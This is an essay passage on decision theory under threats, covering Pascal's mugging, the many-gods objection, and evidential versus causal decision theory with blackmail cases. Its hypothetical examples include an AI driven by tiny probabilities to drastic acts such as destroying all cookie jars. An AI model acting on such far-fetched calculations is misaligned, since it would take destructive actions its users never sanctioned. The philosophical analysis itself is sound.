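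She couldn't have got this figure from conservation of expected evidence. She would have to find out how people who did harm had behaved beforehand. The same study shows that a group of silent people can include nearly all the attackers even though hardly anyone in it is dangerous. At least 75 of the 83 had sent no direct threat, but they came from a country of more than 150 million people. Because attackers were so rare, a public figure had good reason to believe that any particular silent stranger was harmless, and the stranger's silence added very little to that reason.

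These attackers may be a poor guide to people with demands, though. Many wanted fame, revenge or an end to their own suffering, and didn't need the target to agree to anything. Someone who wants the shop shut on Sundays has to tell the shopkeeper, or hope that she guesses. Punishers with a demand are probably more likely to speak up than assassins, so silence would be more reassuring for the shopkeeper than the Secret Service figures suggest.

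Even so, people who want something specific sometimes attack without making a threat first. Sechser leaves the 1973 attacks on Israel out of his dataset because Egypt and Syria made no compellent demand beforehand. An earlier dataset had counted every war between states as a failed threat, and he objects that this exaggerates how often real threats fail. It also treats attackers who made no threat as if they had made one. If a resident can force the shop to close by breaking its only door, he has little to gain from warning the shopkeeper first.

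Someone who doesn't threaten the target may still tell other people what they are considering. Two-thirds of the people in the Secret Service study had said or written things suggesting they were considering an attack, often to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. The shopkeeper might learn more by asking B's friends than by checking her post. If two-thirds of punishers confided in someone who would tell her, and harmless people almost never said such things, hearing nothing from B's friends would lower her credence from 1% to about 0.3%. But the friends might not tell her, and investigators found many of these remarks only because they went looking after an attack.

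None of the studies tests whether A's threat makes B less dangerous, the claim on which the silent-agents argument depends. To test it, a researcher would have to compare how often third parties attack targets who have received a threat and similar targets who haven't. The studies also provide little evidence of contrary agents. The eight motives on the Secret Service's list don't include anger at a target for giving in to somebody else, although revenge for a perceived wrong could cover it.

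Some evidence suggests that one person's violence can lead others to make threats, and that a minority of those others mean them. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* examined 77 adolescents who had threatened a massacre at their own or another school. More than half had positive attitudes toward earlier school shootings. The files showed a clear intention to act in 14 cases (18%) and some preparation in 20 (26%). According to *Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online*, all 77 entered the sample through psychiatric referrals prompted by their threats, so it can't show how the shootings affected teenagers who made no threats.

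## Pascal's mugging and the claim that opposite possibilities cancel

Researchers can count what people did after threatening to attack a school or a neighbouring state, but they can't do the same for threats to use magical powers, because nobody has ever carried one out. A hearer who wants to refuse to pay often appeals to symmetry instead. For all she knows, paying is as likely to cause the disaster as refusing, so the two possibilities cancel and she can keep her money.

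The dispute over this reply goes back to a case in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. He is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he can use the computer that runs it.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. $3\uparrow 3$ is $3^3$, or 27. $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation, and $N$ stands for the result, $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$.

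Standard ways of setting a prior don't make the claim improbable enough to offset $N$. Yudkowsky considers Solomonoff induction, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a prior of roughly $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. The program for the mugger's claim would be long, because it has to describe the outside computer and his connection to it. If it takes a million bits, the prior is about 1 in $10^{301{,}030}$, but dividing $N$ by $10^{301{,}030}$ leaves a number that is still, for practical purposes, $N$. The mugger can also raise the stakes with little effect on the prior, since another arrow makes his claim only slightly longer.

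The size of $N$ is a problem only if the hearer's utility function is unbounded. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If there is no limit to these numbers, $N$ deaths can count as $N$ times as bad as one. Let $V$ be the harm at stake and $c$ the value of five dollars. Let $p$ be the probability that refusing would cause the harm and paying would not, and $q$ the probability that paying would cause it and refusing would not. If only the mugger could cause it, these are her credences that he is a punisher and that he is a contrary agent. Paying has the higher expected value when

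$$(p-q)\,V>c$$

Neither $p$ nor $q$ has to be large. With $N$ deaths at stake, they only need to differ by slightly more than $c/N$, and nobody could estimate a probability that precisely.

Yudkowsky didn't think people should pay the mugger. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars for such a reason. He was more worried about an AI that did the calculation literally, since most people would dismiss the mugger. He had no satisfactory answer and invited readers to find one.

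### The dispute in the comments

Tom McCabe, an early commenter, asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. He compared the threat to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP. Typing them could conceivably set off endless suffering if the beings running our simulation had programmed it strangely, but it could just as easily save lives, so he doesn't worry about typing them. In the notation above, McCabe thinks $p$ and $q$ are equal.

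Another commenter answered, "Because he said so," adding that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so facts about people may not apply to him. If that claim is false, he has opened with an outrageous lie for profit. Someone replied that words and deeds may match less often across all thinking beings than among humans, but the correlation should still be above zero. With stakes of $N$, a correlation barely above zero is enough to matter. One reader accepted that the threat might be very weak evidence, but found it implausible that it was no evidence at all.

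Yudkowsky's own objection was that if an AI calculates $p$ and $q$ instead of assuming that they match, we can't rely on them to be exactly equal. Even if they differed by only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros), multiplying the difference by $N$ would still give practically $N$. A larger $q$ wouldn't help, because the AI would then behave just as unreasonably in the other direction.

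McCabe asked how a computation could find any difference when it has no data about how his typing affects those lives. Another reader agreed, arguing that the reversed hypothesis is as complex as the original and has the same evidence. This is at least arguable for the keyboard, though a single extra bit of program length would halve a prior. It doesn't work for the mugger, because he has named only one of the two opposite outcomes, and his naming it is data. One commenter made the asymmetry more obvious by supposing that the same man had mugged the hearer before, over minor things, and had kept his word every time.

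### Balanced before he speaks, or after

McCabe's example shows at most that $p$ and $q$ are equal before anyone makes a threat. This doesn't protect the hearer, because when $p$ and $q$ are equal, the mugger's words have the most influence on what she should do.

Smaller numbers make this easier to see. Suppose $10^{30}$ lives are at stake, $p$ and $q$ are both $10^{-20}$, and five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, because a charity could save a life for $5,000. Before the mugger speaks, she expects ten billion deaths from refusing and ten billion from paying. These cancel, so she keeps her money. His threat then raises $p$ by one part in a trillion and leaves $q$ alone. Now $p$ exceeds $q$ by $10^{-32}$, so with $10^{30}$ lives at stake, paying saves an expected hundredth of a life. That is ten times what the five dollars is worth, so she should pay.

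She would be safe if $p$ and $q$ were equal after he had spoken, or if $q$ were larger. In this example, they would have to agree to within about one part in ten trillion. With $N$ lives at stake, they would have to agree so closely that only a proof of exact equality could establish it. Such a proof would have to show either that his words are no evidence at all or that they support both possibilities equally.

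Conservation of expected evidence makes an earlier balance between $p$ and $q$ even less useful. The prior difference between them is an average over what the stranger might do, including saying nothing. If that average is zero and a threat would raise the difference above zero, his silence must lower it below zero. The hearer would then have a reason to pay strangers who threaten her and a reason not to give money to strangers who don't. With high enough stakes, either reason would outweigh everything else she cares about.

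A tiny shift in credence may not change the decision of a hearer whose credences weren't balanced to begin with. As a commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* remarked, a shift of 1/googolplex dominates her decision only if her credences were already balanced to within 1/googolplex. If $q$ had started a thousandth higher than $p$ in the smaller example, refusing would have been better by ten million expected lives, and a rise of one part in a trillion in $p$ would not have changed her decision.

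So the remark does show that the mugger's words needn't be decisive. But this hearer escapes him only because a larger imbalance between two remote possibilities already controls what she does. Even before he spoke, she would have spent a fortune to keep five dollars from reaching him. A commenter, Kindly, pointed out more generally that a very similar problem arises without any mugger. Another reader gave the example of a god who tortures people for eternity if they steal from the cookie jar. The existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for such a god, which might seem to give an AI reason to destroy all cookie jars. Some other far-fetched hypothesis would probably outweigh that one, but then something equally strange would determine the AI's actions. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the core of the problem.

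### Later attempts to find an exact opposite

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter revived a more careful version of the symmetry argument. He argued that a hypothesis detailed enough to connect five dollars to $N$ deaths is very long, and that anyone who considers hypotheses of that length must also consider equally probable ones that predict the opposite. Since the mugger has offered no evidence for his hypothesis over its opposite, the net expected harm is negligible.

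The reply compared the mugger with an ordinary gunman. A man who says "Give me money or I'll shoot you" might conceivably shoot only people who pay, or might reward bravery with millions. His words, and what everyone knows about muggers, make both much less likely than his shooting someone who refuses. If he claims to hold a ray gun or a black hole generator instead, the hearer should doubt more and more that he has the weapon. But that doesn't seem to give her a reason to stop thinking that refusing is more dangerous than paying if he does have it.

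The reply separates two quantities that the symmetry argument treats as one. Let $a$ be the probability that the mugger has the power he claims. Let $d$ be the probability that he would cause the harm after a refusal, given that he has the power, minus the probability that he would cause it after a payment. Ignoring everyone else, $p-q$ is $a\times d$. More extravagant claims reduce $a$, perhaps enormously. But the possibilities cancel only if $d$ is zero, and a more extravagant claim doesn't obviously make it zero. If $a$ is $10^{-15}$ and $d$ is only 0.01, $p-q$ is $10^{-17}$, which is still an expected difference of $10^{13}$ lives when $10^{30}$ are at stake.

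A user named Sanjay turned the symmetry into a general test in *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If some reasoning seems to support an action, and equally valid reasoning supports an incompatible action, he treats the case as a mugging and ignores it. In the original case, he imagines an "anti-mugger" who will reward Pascal generously for refusing. He sees no reason to favour the mugger over the anti-mugger, even though Pascal can see and hear only the mugger.

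One commenter pointed out that the two would have to be almost exactly equal to cancel, and gave a reason to think they aren't. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so hearing someone say something is always at least a small reason to believe it. Even if the hearer thinks these philosophers are almost certainly wrong, she shouldn't be completely sure, and her remaining doubt gives actual testimony a slight edge over testimony she has made up. Suppose she is 99% sure that the mugger's words are no evidence, and thinks $d$ is 0.01 if they are. Her overall value for $d$ is then 0.0001.

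Sanjay's test works better on another of his examples. A prophet with a perfect record of a hundred specific predictions warns that her country will explode unless every able-bodied adult stamps the correct foot at the same moment. She doesn't say which foot, and stamping the wrong one might destroy the country at once. A politician starts a Left Foot movement. Sanjay would ignore it, and here the balance he relies on remains after the warning, because the warning supports left and right equally. If she had said "left", nobody would still think the two feet were equally likely to be correct. The mugger's threat is like a warning that names a foot, because it supports one possibility more than its opposite.

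Another commenter on Sanjay's post proposed a different offset. If vast rewards are possible at all, the hearer might do better to keep her money for a real wizard, or spend the time looking for flaws in the simulation. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* includes a similar suggestion that there are probably better ways to produce huge numbers of happy minds than giving money to muggers. This argument compares the options after the threat, so it doesn't need opposite possibilities to cancel exactly. But as another commenter replied, the mugger can always name a larger reward, and the value of the alternatives then has to grow too. Even if it does, the hearer avoids paying him only by pursuing some other tiny chance.

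The cancellation reply still appeared in October 2025, in MattAlexander's LessWrong post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* The post covers nine possible rules for deciding when a gamble depends too much on a tiny probability. In the seventh, the hearer isn't sure whether a being from outside the simulation would keep its word or do the opposite to mess with her. If she can't tell which choice has the higher expected value, perhaps either choice is permissible.

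This is weaker than saying that the two possibilities cancel, and it may be easier to defend. Suppose she can't put an exact number on either $p$ or $q$ and says only that each lies somewhere between 1 and 3 in $10^{20}$. A threat that raises both ends of the range for $p$ by one part in a trillion leaves the ranges overlapping almost completely, so it needn't determine what she should do. If $p$ and $q$ were exact and equal, the same increase would break the tie. The drawback is that this view only permits her to refuse. She may equally well pay, and no amount of symmetry would rule that out.

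MattAlexander's own objection is that the same reasoning interferes with ordinary choices. Suppose a friend gives you a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning $50 million, so it's worth five dollars on average. But the beings who run our simulation might hate gambling and punish you severely for accepting the ticket. Are you more than 99.99999% sure that they won't? They might reward gamblers instead, though he finds that even more speculative. Anyone who uses strange possibilities to offset other strange possibilities has to explain why such possibilities don't also outweigh the five dollars.

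### Threats that count against themselves

In a different proposal on LessWrong, the opposite possibilities are at least weighed at the right time. The proposal is that a large enough threat is evidence against the harm threatened. The argument is that the greater the harm the mugger names, the more likely he is to be trying to outbid every rival threat, and that this probability approaches certainty as the harm grows. Someone doing this chooses his claim for reasons unrelated to its truth, so the probability that the claim is true approaches zero. Eventually it falls below the probability of the contrary claim, that paying him would cause the disaster.

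The problem is in the last step, because the first three steps are about $p$. It's reasonable to become more suspicious as the number grows, and in some cases a threat can have a likelihood ratio below 1. But someone who is lying about his powers can't punish people for either refusing or paying, so $q$ should fall too. When a man is almost certainly lying about what he will do, by far the most likely alternative is that he will do nothing. To put $q$ above $p$, the hearer would need some reason to think that someone who had such powers and made such a threat would tend to do the opposite of what he said.

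If the last step did work, a mugger who understood it could exploit it by announcing that he would kill $N$ people if the hearer gave him five dollars. By the same reasoning, his threat would count against itself, and she would have to pay.

In a related example from the same forum, one person among seven billion knows a ten-word back-door key that can destroy an AI. Someone claims to be that person, refuses to offer any proof and demands 20 dollars. The example's inventor thinks this makes the claimant less likely to be the keyholder than before, which is plausible, because a real keyholder could easily have recited two or three of the words as proof. Since there is exactly one keyholder, whatever probability the claimant loses must go to the other seven billion people, who have said nothing.

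So in this unusual case, a threat does make people who have not made one more dangerous, for the same reason as in the town with a known number of punishers. But if his demand halves his own chance, everyone else's combined chance rises by about one in 14 billion. The inventor also concedes that the argument works only against people who make threats, so it doesn't help an agent that worries about remote possibilities without being prompted.

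### Many gods and many muggers

Answering one improbable being with another is a much older idea than the mugging. Pascal's wager is the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. The many-gods objection is that other possible gods might reward disbelief, or belief in one of their rivals. Pasternack (2012) notes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that the objection is widely regarded as decisive. Yudkowsky thinks it easily defeats the original wager, and mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven.

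The objection works so well against the wager because the stakes are infinite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a god who is a million times as likely as another doesn't offer a better expected reward. In the mugging, the probabilities and stakes are all finite, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry stresses, so a slightly more likely being offers a slightly better expected reward. If the prize is large enough, that slight advantage is enough to determine the choice.

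Hiller and Hasan acknowledge that Yudkowsky had rejected this response, but try to make it work for finite stakes. Their dialogue continues one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, in which the mugger has no weapon and promises a reward instead. The mugger keeps raising his offer and finally claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation, Pascal tries four other answers before a passer-by gives the many-muggers defence.

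He could give a fixed minimum probability that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises, but then the mugger can promise enough to overcome it. He could refuse to give any probability, but he has no independent reason to refuse here and not elsewhere. His most interesting attempt is to let the probability shrink as the promise grows. He puts the chance of getting $n$ days of bliss, if the mugger promises $n$ days, at

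$$\frac{1}{10^6\,(n+1000)}$$

He also guesses that the mugger will promise $n$ days with probability $1/2^n$. The expected reward is then a tiny fraction of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet.

The mugger responds by bringing silent agents into the argument on his own side. He says his boss has assured him that if he were going to offer $n$ days, $2^n$ others like him would be silently promising the same. Multiplying each term of Pascal's sum by $2^n$ cancels the $1/2^n$ and leaves

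$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{n}{10^6\,(n+1000)}$$

The terms now approach one millionth instead of zero, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in $10^{18}$ that these others exist, but dividing an infinite sum by $10^{18}$ doesn't make it finite. He can avoid this by using a function that falls even faster, but the mugger objects that he is choosing a new function each time to get the answer he wants.

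The passer-by then suggests that one of the silent figures might reward Pascal for declining, which leads to Hiller and Hasan's condition for ignoring an offer. They call a possibility salient once it has entered a person's calculation. A person may ignore a newly salient possibility if another possibility that wasn't salient before has the same probability and equal value but favors the other choice. To ignore a whole series of possibilities, the person needs a matching series, with each member of one paired with a member of the other.

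The condition doesn't let Pascal ignore small probabilities in general. A car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the risk counts. He should also step back from a mugger who might knock him out. The chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but stepping back lowers it for every one of them. Hiller and Hasan apply the condition to what Pascal has reason to believe, and allow that in some objective sense one possibility may be more likely than its opposite. They also accept that if the two didn't match, perhaps he should take the offer.

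Whether the opposite possibilities match after the mugger has spoken is therefore crucial, and Hiller and Hasan address this. When the mugger protests that he has given his word, Pascal answers that his story may be about as unlikely as any other that overturns the laws of nature. This gives all such stories roughly the same very low probability. Their probabilities can't be exactly equal, because some of the stories contain others and add further details. The passer-by then argues that a being with such powers wouldn't bother with a wallet, so by Bayes' rule the offer is evidence against the powers. This second argument does apply after the offer, and it needs only an inequality, because Pascal may refuse as long as paying isn't better than refusing.

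Even so, it doesn't seem to be enough. It lowers the probability $a$ that the mugger has powers, but not the difference $d$ between what he would do after a payment and after a refusal. The passer-by makes up for this by weighing the mugger's possible generosity to those who pay against the bystanders' possible generosity to those who refuse, but this leaves out the bystanders who might reward payment.

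Suppose there are 3 chances in $10^{20}$ that the mugger would reward payment and 1 in $10^{20}$ that he would reward refusal, while each of 100 bystanders has 2 chances in $10^{20}$ of rewarding payment and the same chance of rewarding refusal. If the rewards are equal and add up, the totals, in units of one chance in $10^{20}$, are 203 for paying and 201 for refusing. With a million bystanders, each total is about two million, but the difference is still 2, because the bystanders add equally to both totals and only the mugger adds more to one. The bystanders could outweigh that difference only if Pascal had some reason to think that they reward refusal more than payment.

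This objection still holds if there are infinitely many possibilities on both sides. If every kind of outcome occurs infinitely often on each side, the outcomes can still be paired perfectly after the mugger adds another to his side. But they can also be paired so that some are left unmatched on whichever side we choose, and the expected values are no longer defined. The perfect pairing therefore supports refusing no more than it supports paying.

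Nobody seems to have published a reply to Hiller and Hasan's paper, but philosophers have challenged the many-gods objection it grew out of. Pasternack defends the wager by treating it as a decision under ignorance, rather than by using criteria from a theological tradition. Jackson and Rogers argue in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that the many-gods objection is a formal problem for the wager, not a substantive one. They say the same of the "mixed strategy" objection, according to which someone who decides to believe only if her lottery ticket wins also has an infinite expected reward.

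A reader of Yudkowsky's post had put a similar doubt more simply. If choosing 1 at your table wins you a lottery ticket and choosing 0 doesn't, you should choose 1, however many other tables are running their own games. The bystanders in the alley are like the other tables, unless Pascal's response to the mugger affects what they do.

*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* defends the wager by arguing that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one. If the same were true of muggers, Pascal might be blameless for considering only the one in front of him. Hiller and Hasan would have to reject this extension, since they think the mugger's trick is to make Pascal ignore possibilities that should count. They could reasonably say that a living religious tradition gives its members better grounds for ignoring rival religions than a stranger in an alley gives Pascal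 for ignoring other possible muggers.

### Answers that need no cancellation

Other answers to the mugger don't depend on $p$ and $q$ being equal. For example, if the hearer's utility function is bounded, there is a limit to how bad any number of deaths can be, and past some point adding arrows gains the mugger nothing. But as Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, if the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, a bounded theory can recommend prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

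Another approach is to penalise large claims. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a hypothesis in which one person can decide the fate of $N$ others should get a prior of around $1/N$, because hardly any of those $N$ people could be in such a position. The prior then shrinks as fast as the stakes grow. Yudkowsky discusses a problem with this in *Pascal's Muggle*, a follow-up to his original post. A hearer who applied the penalty strictly would still disbelieve the mugger even after he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared, because no evidence that a human brain can take in would be strong enough to overcome so small a prior.

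Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks that the hearer may ignore a possibility if it is outlandish, whatever its probability. An outcome is outlandish if it could occur only in models of the world that she barely believes. In his test case, if she gives a warlord pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Snow then is extremely unlikely, but it doesn't conflict with how she thinks the world works, so she should take the chance. The mugger's promise depends on interdimensional magic, which does conflict with it, so she may refuse him without finding an opposite possibility to offset his promise.

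## When your own response is part of the evidence

Some philosophers think the hearer should treat her own choice as evidence when she decides what to do, in addition to evidence from other people, such as a letter, an empty letterbox or a stranger's words. On this view, if the shopkeeper refuses A's demand, she may learn something from her refusal about who would have bothered to threaten her.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news if you performed it, while causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. Acts that are good news usually have good effects too, as Weirich (2015) notes in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed's defence of EDT.

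EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) supposes that the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take one box then get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one. CDT recommends taking both, because the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 either way.

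Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories so that they differ in a single term. Let $R$ be a response the hearer could make, let $K$ range over the possible states of everything her response can't influence, and let $V(K,R)$ be the expected value of the response in each state. Then

$$\text{EDT: }\sum_K P(K\mid R)\,V(K,R)\qquad\qquad \text{CDT: }\sum_K P(K)\,V(K,R)$$

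All these probabilities are the shopkeeper's after she has read her post. Her credence about A rises from 1% to 28.8%, and her credence about B falls when he sends nothing. Both changes follow from the ordinary rules of probability. Both theories start from those figures, so updating on a threat doesn't commit anyone to EDT.

The theories usually agree about the shop as well. Here $K$ is whether A is a punisher, and the shopkeeper's decision normally gives her no further evidence about $K$. But suppose A wants a weekly loaf that costs her as much as half a window, and that bluffers are good judges of character. Punishers write with probability 0.8 to anyone, while other people write with probability 0.036 to a shopkeeper who will give in and 0.004 to one who won't. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either kind, the letter still raises her probability that A is a punisher to 28.8%.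 Refusing would show that she was a poor target for a bluffer, which would raise that probability to 66.9%, while giving in would lower it to 18.3%. Under EDT, the expected cost of refusing is therefore two-thirds of a window, which is more than the bread costs, so she should hand it over. Under CDT, the probability is 28.8% whatever she does, so refusing has the lower expected cost and she should keep the bread.

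Ellery Eells offered a defence of EDT in 1984 that would remove this disagreement. If the shopkeeper already knows her own temperament, her credence about A reflects it before she decides, and she learns nothing more about A by deciding. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after a case in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. A smoker who has noticed the urge (the "tickle") already has evidence of the condition, and lighting the cigarette adds no more.

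### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case that the tickle defence doesn't cover. An AI agent invests in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code, can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message, and finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a prepared message in exactly two situations:

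- there is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay $100 million on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent won't pay.

The message explains this rule, doesn't reveal which situation holds, and asks for the $100 million.

This isn't a conditional threat, because the researcher has no part in the scandal and wouldn't cause one if the agent refused. Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" for the same reason in the LessWrong wiki entry *Termite dilemma*, where the bad news is a termite infestation and the sender asks for $1,000.

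| | An agent that pays | An agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving the message | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a scandal, given the message | 0% | 100% |
| Chance of a scandal, given no message | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of a scandal overall | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

Conservation of expected evidence explains the fourth row. For the agent that pays, the average is $0.996\times 0+0.004\times 1$, and for the agent that refuses it is $0.004\times 1+0.996\times 0$. Both come to 0.4%, since neither policy affects the chief executive. The policies differ only in when the message arrives. An agent that pays gets the message when there is no scandal, and loses $100 million. In the other 0.4% of cases, it gets no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. An agent that refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal, so it loses $150 million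 0.4% of the time and nothing otherwise. *Termite dilemma* points out that the message is a free warning for such an agent.

Under EDT, the agent should still pay once the message has arrived, because paying is better news than refusing. Given the message, paying means there is no scandal and the loss is $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and the loss is $150 million.

The agent's response is stronger evidence here than the message. Suppose the agent starts out evenly unsure whether it would pay. The message is then equally likely with or without a scandal, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a scandal stays at 0.4%. But the agent should now be 99.6% sure that it will pay. Learning that it has paid would lower the chance of a scandal to zero, and learning that it has refused would raise it to 100%. Weighted by 99.6% and 0.4%, these average to 0.4%, as the theorem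 requires. EDT is consistent with the theorem, but it compares the two results separately and chooses to pay because paying goes with no scandal.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that self-knowledge can't help an EDT agent in a case like this. Even if it understands its own motives completely, paying and refusing still correlate with different facts about the scandal. Asking whether the agent would stand by its choice after making it doesn't help either, since an agent that knows it is going to pay still prefers to pay. The only exception is an agent that gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because it can't work out what paying would indicate.

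The case needs an extraordinary predictor, at least with these sums. If the researcher were right 99% of the time, most messages to an agent that refuses would result from mistaken predictions when there was no scandal. Given the message and a refusal, the chance of a scandal would be about 28%. The expected loss would be some $43 million, less than the $100 million demanded, so EDT would refuse too. With a demand of $100 million and a potential loss of $150 million, EDT pays only if the researcher errs less than about once in 500 predictions. A smaller demand would require less accuracy.

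### What defenders of EDT can say

Among agents that receive the message from a perfect predictor, those that pay always lose less than those that refuse. Defenders of EDT argue similarly that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Schwarz, a philosopher who favours CDT, answers that such comparisons count only if everyone faces the same choice. If a host offers a fine menu to followers of one theory and rotten meat to followers of another, the better meal doesn't show that the first theory is right. The agents that receive the message also start in different situations, since those that refuse had a scandal to begin with and those that pay did not.

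A defender can use this answer to object to the $100.2 million figure, since the researcher sends far more messages to agents that pay. A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* makes roughly this argument, saying that blackmail is a kind of attack and that followers of any decision theory will do badly if attackers single them out. The commenter adds that real ransomware victims often pay and think they are better off for it.

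This is a fair warning against judging a theory by one hostile environment, but anyone who wanted $100 million would have a reason to send the message, with or without a grudge against EDT. EDT's recommendation also changes over time. It recommends paying after the message arrives, but if the agent could commit itself before any message came, EDT would recommend committing to refuse, because the commitment would be no evidence about the scandal and would cut the agent's expected loss to $0.6 million.

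In *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter asks why anyone would add a requirement of physical causation to the simple rule of picking the option with the best predicted result. Isaacs and Levinstein see the appeal of that rule. Someone working out how well she would do by performing an act $R$ wants to consider only worlds in which she performs it, and the probability of $K$ in those worlds is $P(K\mid R)$. They don't think Newcomb's problem shows that EDT is irrational, but they think David Lewis was right in 1981 to accuse it of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and they support this with a case that has no exotic predictor.

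In one case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a coloured light, which is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. When he sees red, he can pay a dollar to make sure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure of torture. If he does pay, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, so his credence in torture should be between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, although paying does nothing except make a later light less informative.

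Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the figures depend on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. They also report Ahmed's reply to the charge that EDT is like an ostrich with its head in the sand. He would say that only of a theory that recommended changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend the pill.

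The wider dispute between CDT and EDT is still open. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT, that some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, and that a new theory must handle both. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that CDT recommends the right choice in two realistic problems often compared with Newcomb's, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

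### When people threaten because they expect payment

In evidential blackmail, the agent's policy changes how often it hears from the researcher but not how often it suffers the harm. In ordinary extortion, the policy can also change how often the harm happens, because the danger comes from the threat itself. If nobody expects the shopkeeper to give in, a bluffer gains nothing by writing, and someone who would break a window only to enforce a demand has no reason to make the demand or break the window.

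Soares and Fallenstein give a version with the same sums. A researcher has written a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher predicts perfectly and releases the virus only once confident that the agent will pay. An agent with a policy of refusing therefore never sees the virus, while a CDT agent sees it and pays, because by then paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. An EDT agent would also pay at that point.

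Before the researcher read the agent's code, CDT would have favoured a commitment to refuse, since the commitment would have caused a different prediction. But suppose the researcher has already copied the code, and the agent now has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. CDT recommends against this, because nothing the agent does now can affect a prediction based on the old copy. If the agent expects the researcher to predict that it will pay, CDT may even recommend spending up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since the rewrite would turn a loss of $100 million into one of at least $150 million.

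Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent instead choose a policy, a rule fixed in advance for how to respond to each possible observation. The agent works out which rule it would have expected to serve it best before it knew whether there was a virus, and follows that rule when the virus appears. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, adds that the agent should choose as if it were setting its decision procedure's output wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in the researcher's copy. An agent that follows this theory refuses to pay in both of the researcher's schemes. A CDT agent also refuses in evidential blackmail, for the simpler reason that paying doesn't prevent a scandal.

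The obvious objection is that the threat has already arrived. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. She will never be in this position again, and nobody else would learn from her refusal. He thinks she would be insane not to pay. She is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, even if people who refuse rarely are. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

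Many real cases don't force this choice, because threats are repeated and people hear how earlier ones were answered. Suppose a shopkeeper known for giving in gets ten demands a year and pays half the price of a window each time, for a total of five windows. If she were known for refusing, she would get only two demands, from people so determined that 80% of them would carry out the threat. She would then lose only 1.6 windows a year on average. CDT can recommend refusing because a refusal today causes fewer demands next year. On the day of a threat, she is still worse off than someone who would pay, since a threat to her is more likely to be sincere and she won't pay to prevent it.

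Her policy saves her windows only if it deters people from threatening her. If eight of the ten wrote anyway, she would lose 6.4 windows by refusing and would do better to give in. Some threateners want to punish her more than they want the payment, and others don't know or care how she usually responds. A calculating one might adopt his own policy of threatening everyone and carrying out every threat, hoping that people will learn to give in. Each side is then waiting for the other to adapt, and neither has a better claim to have committed first.

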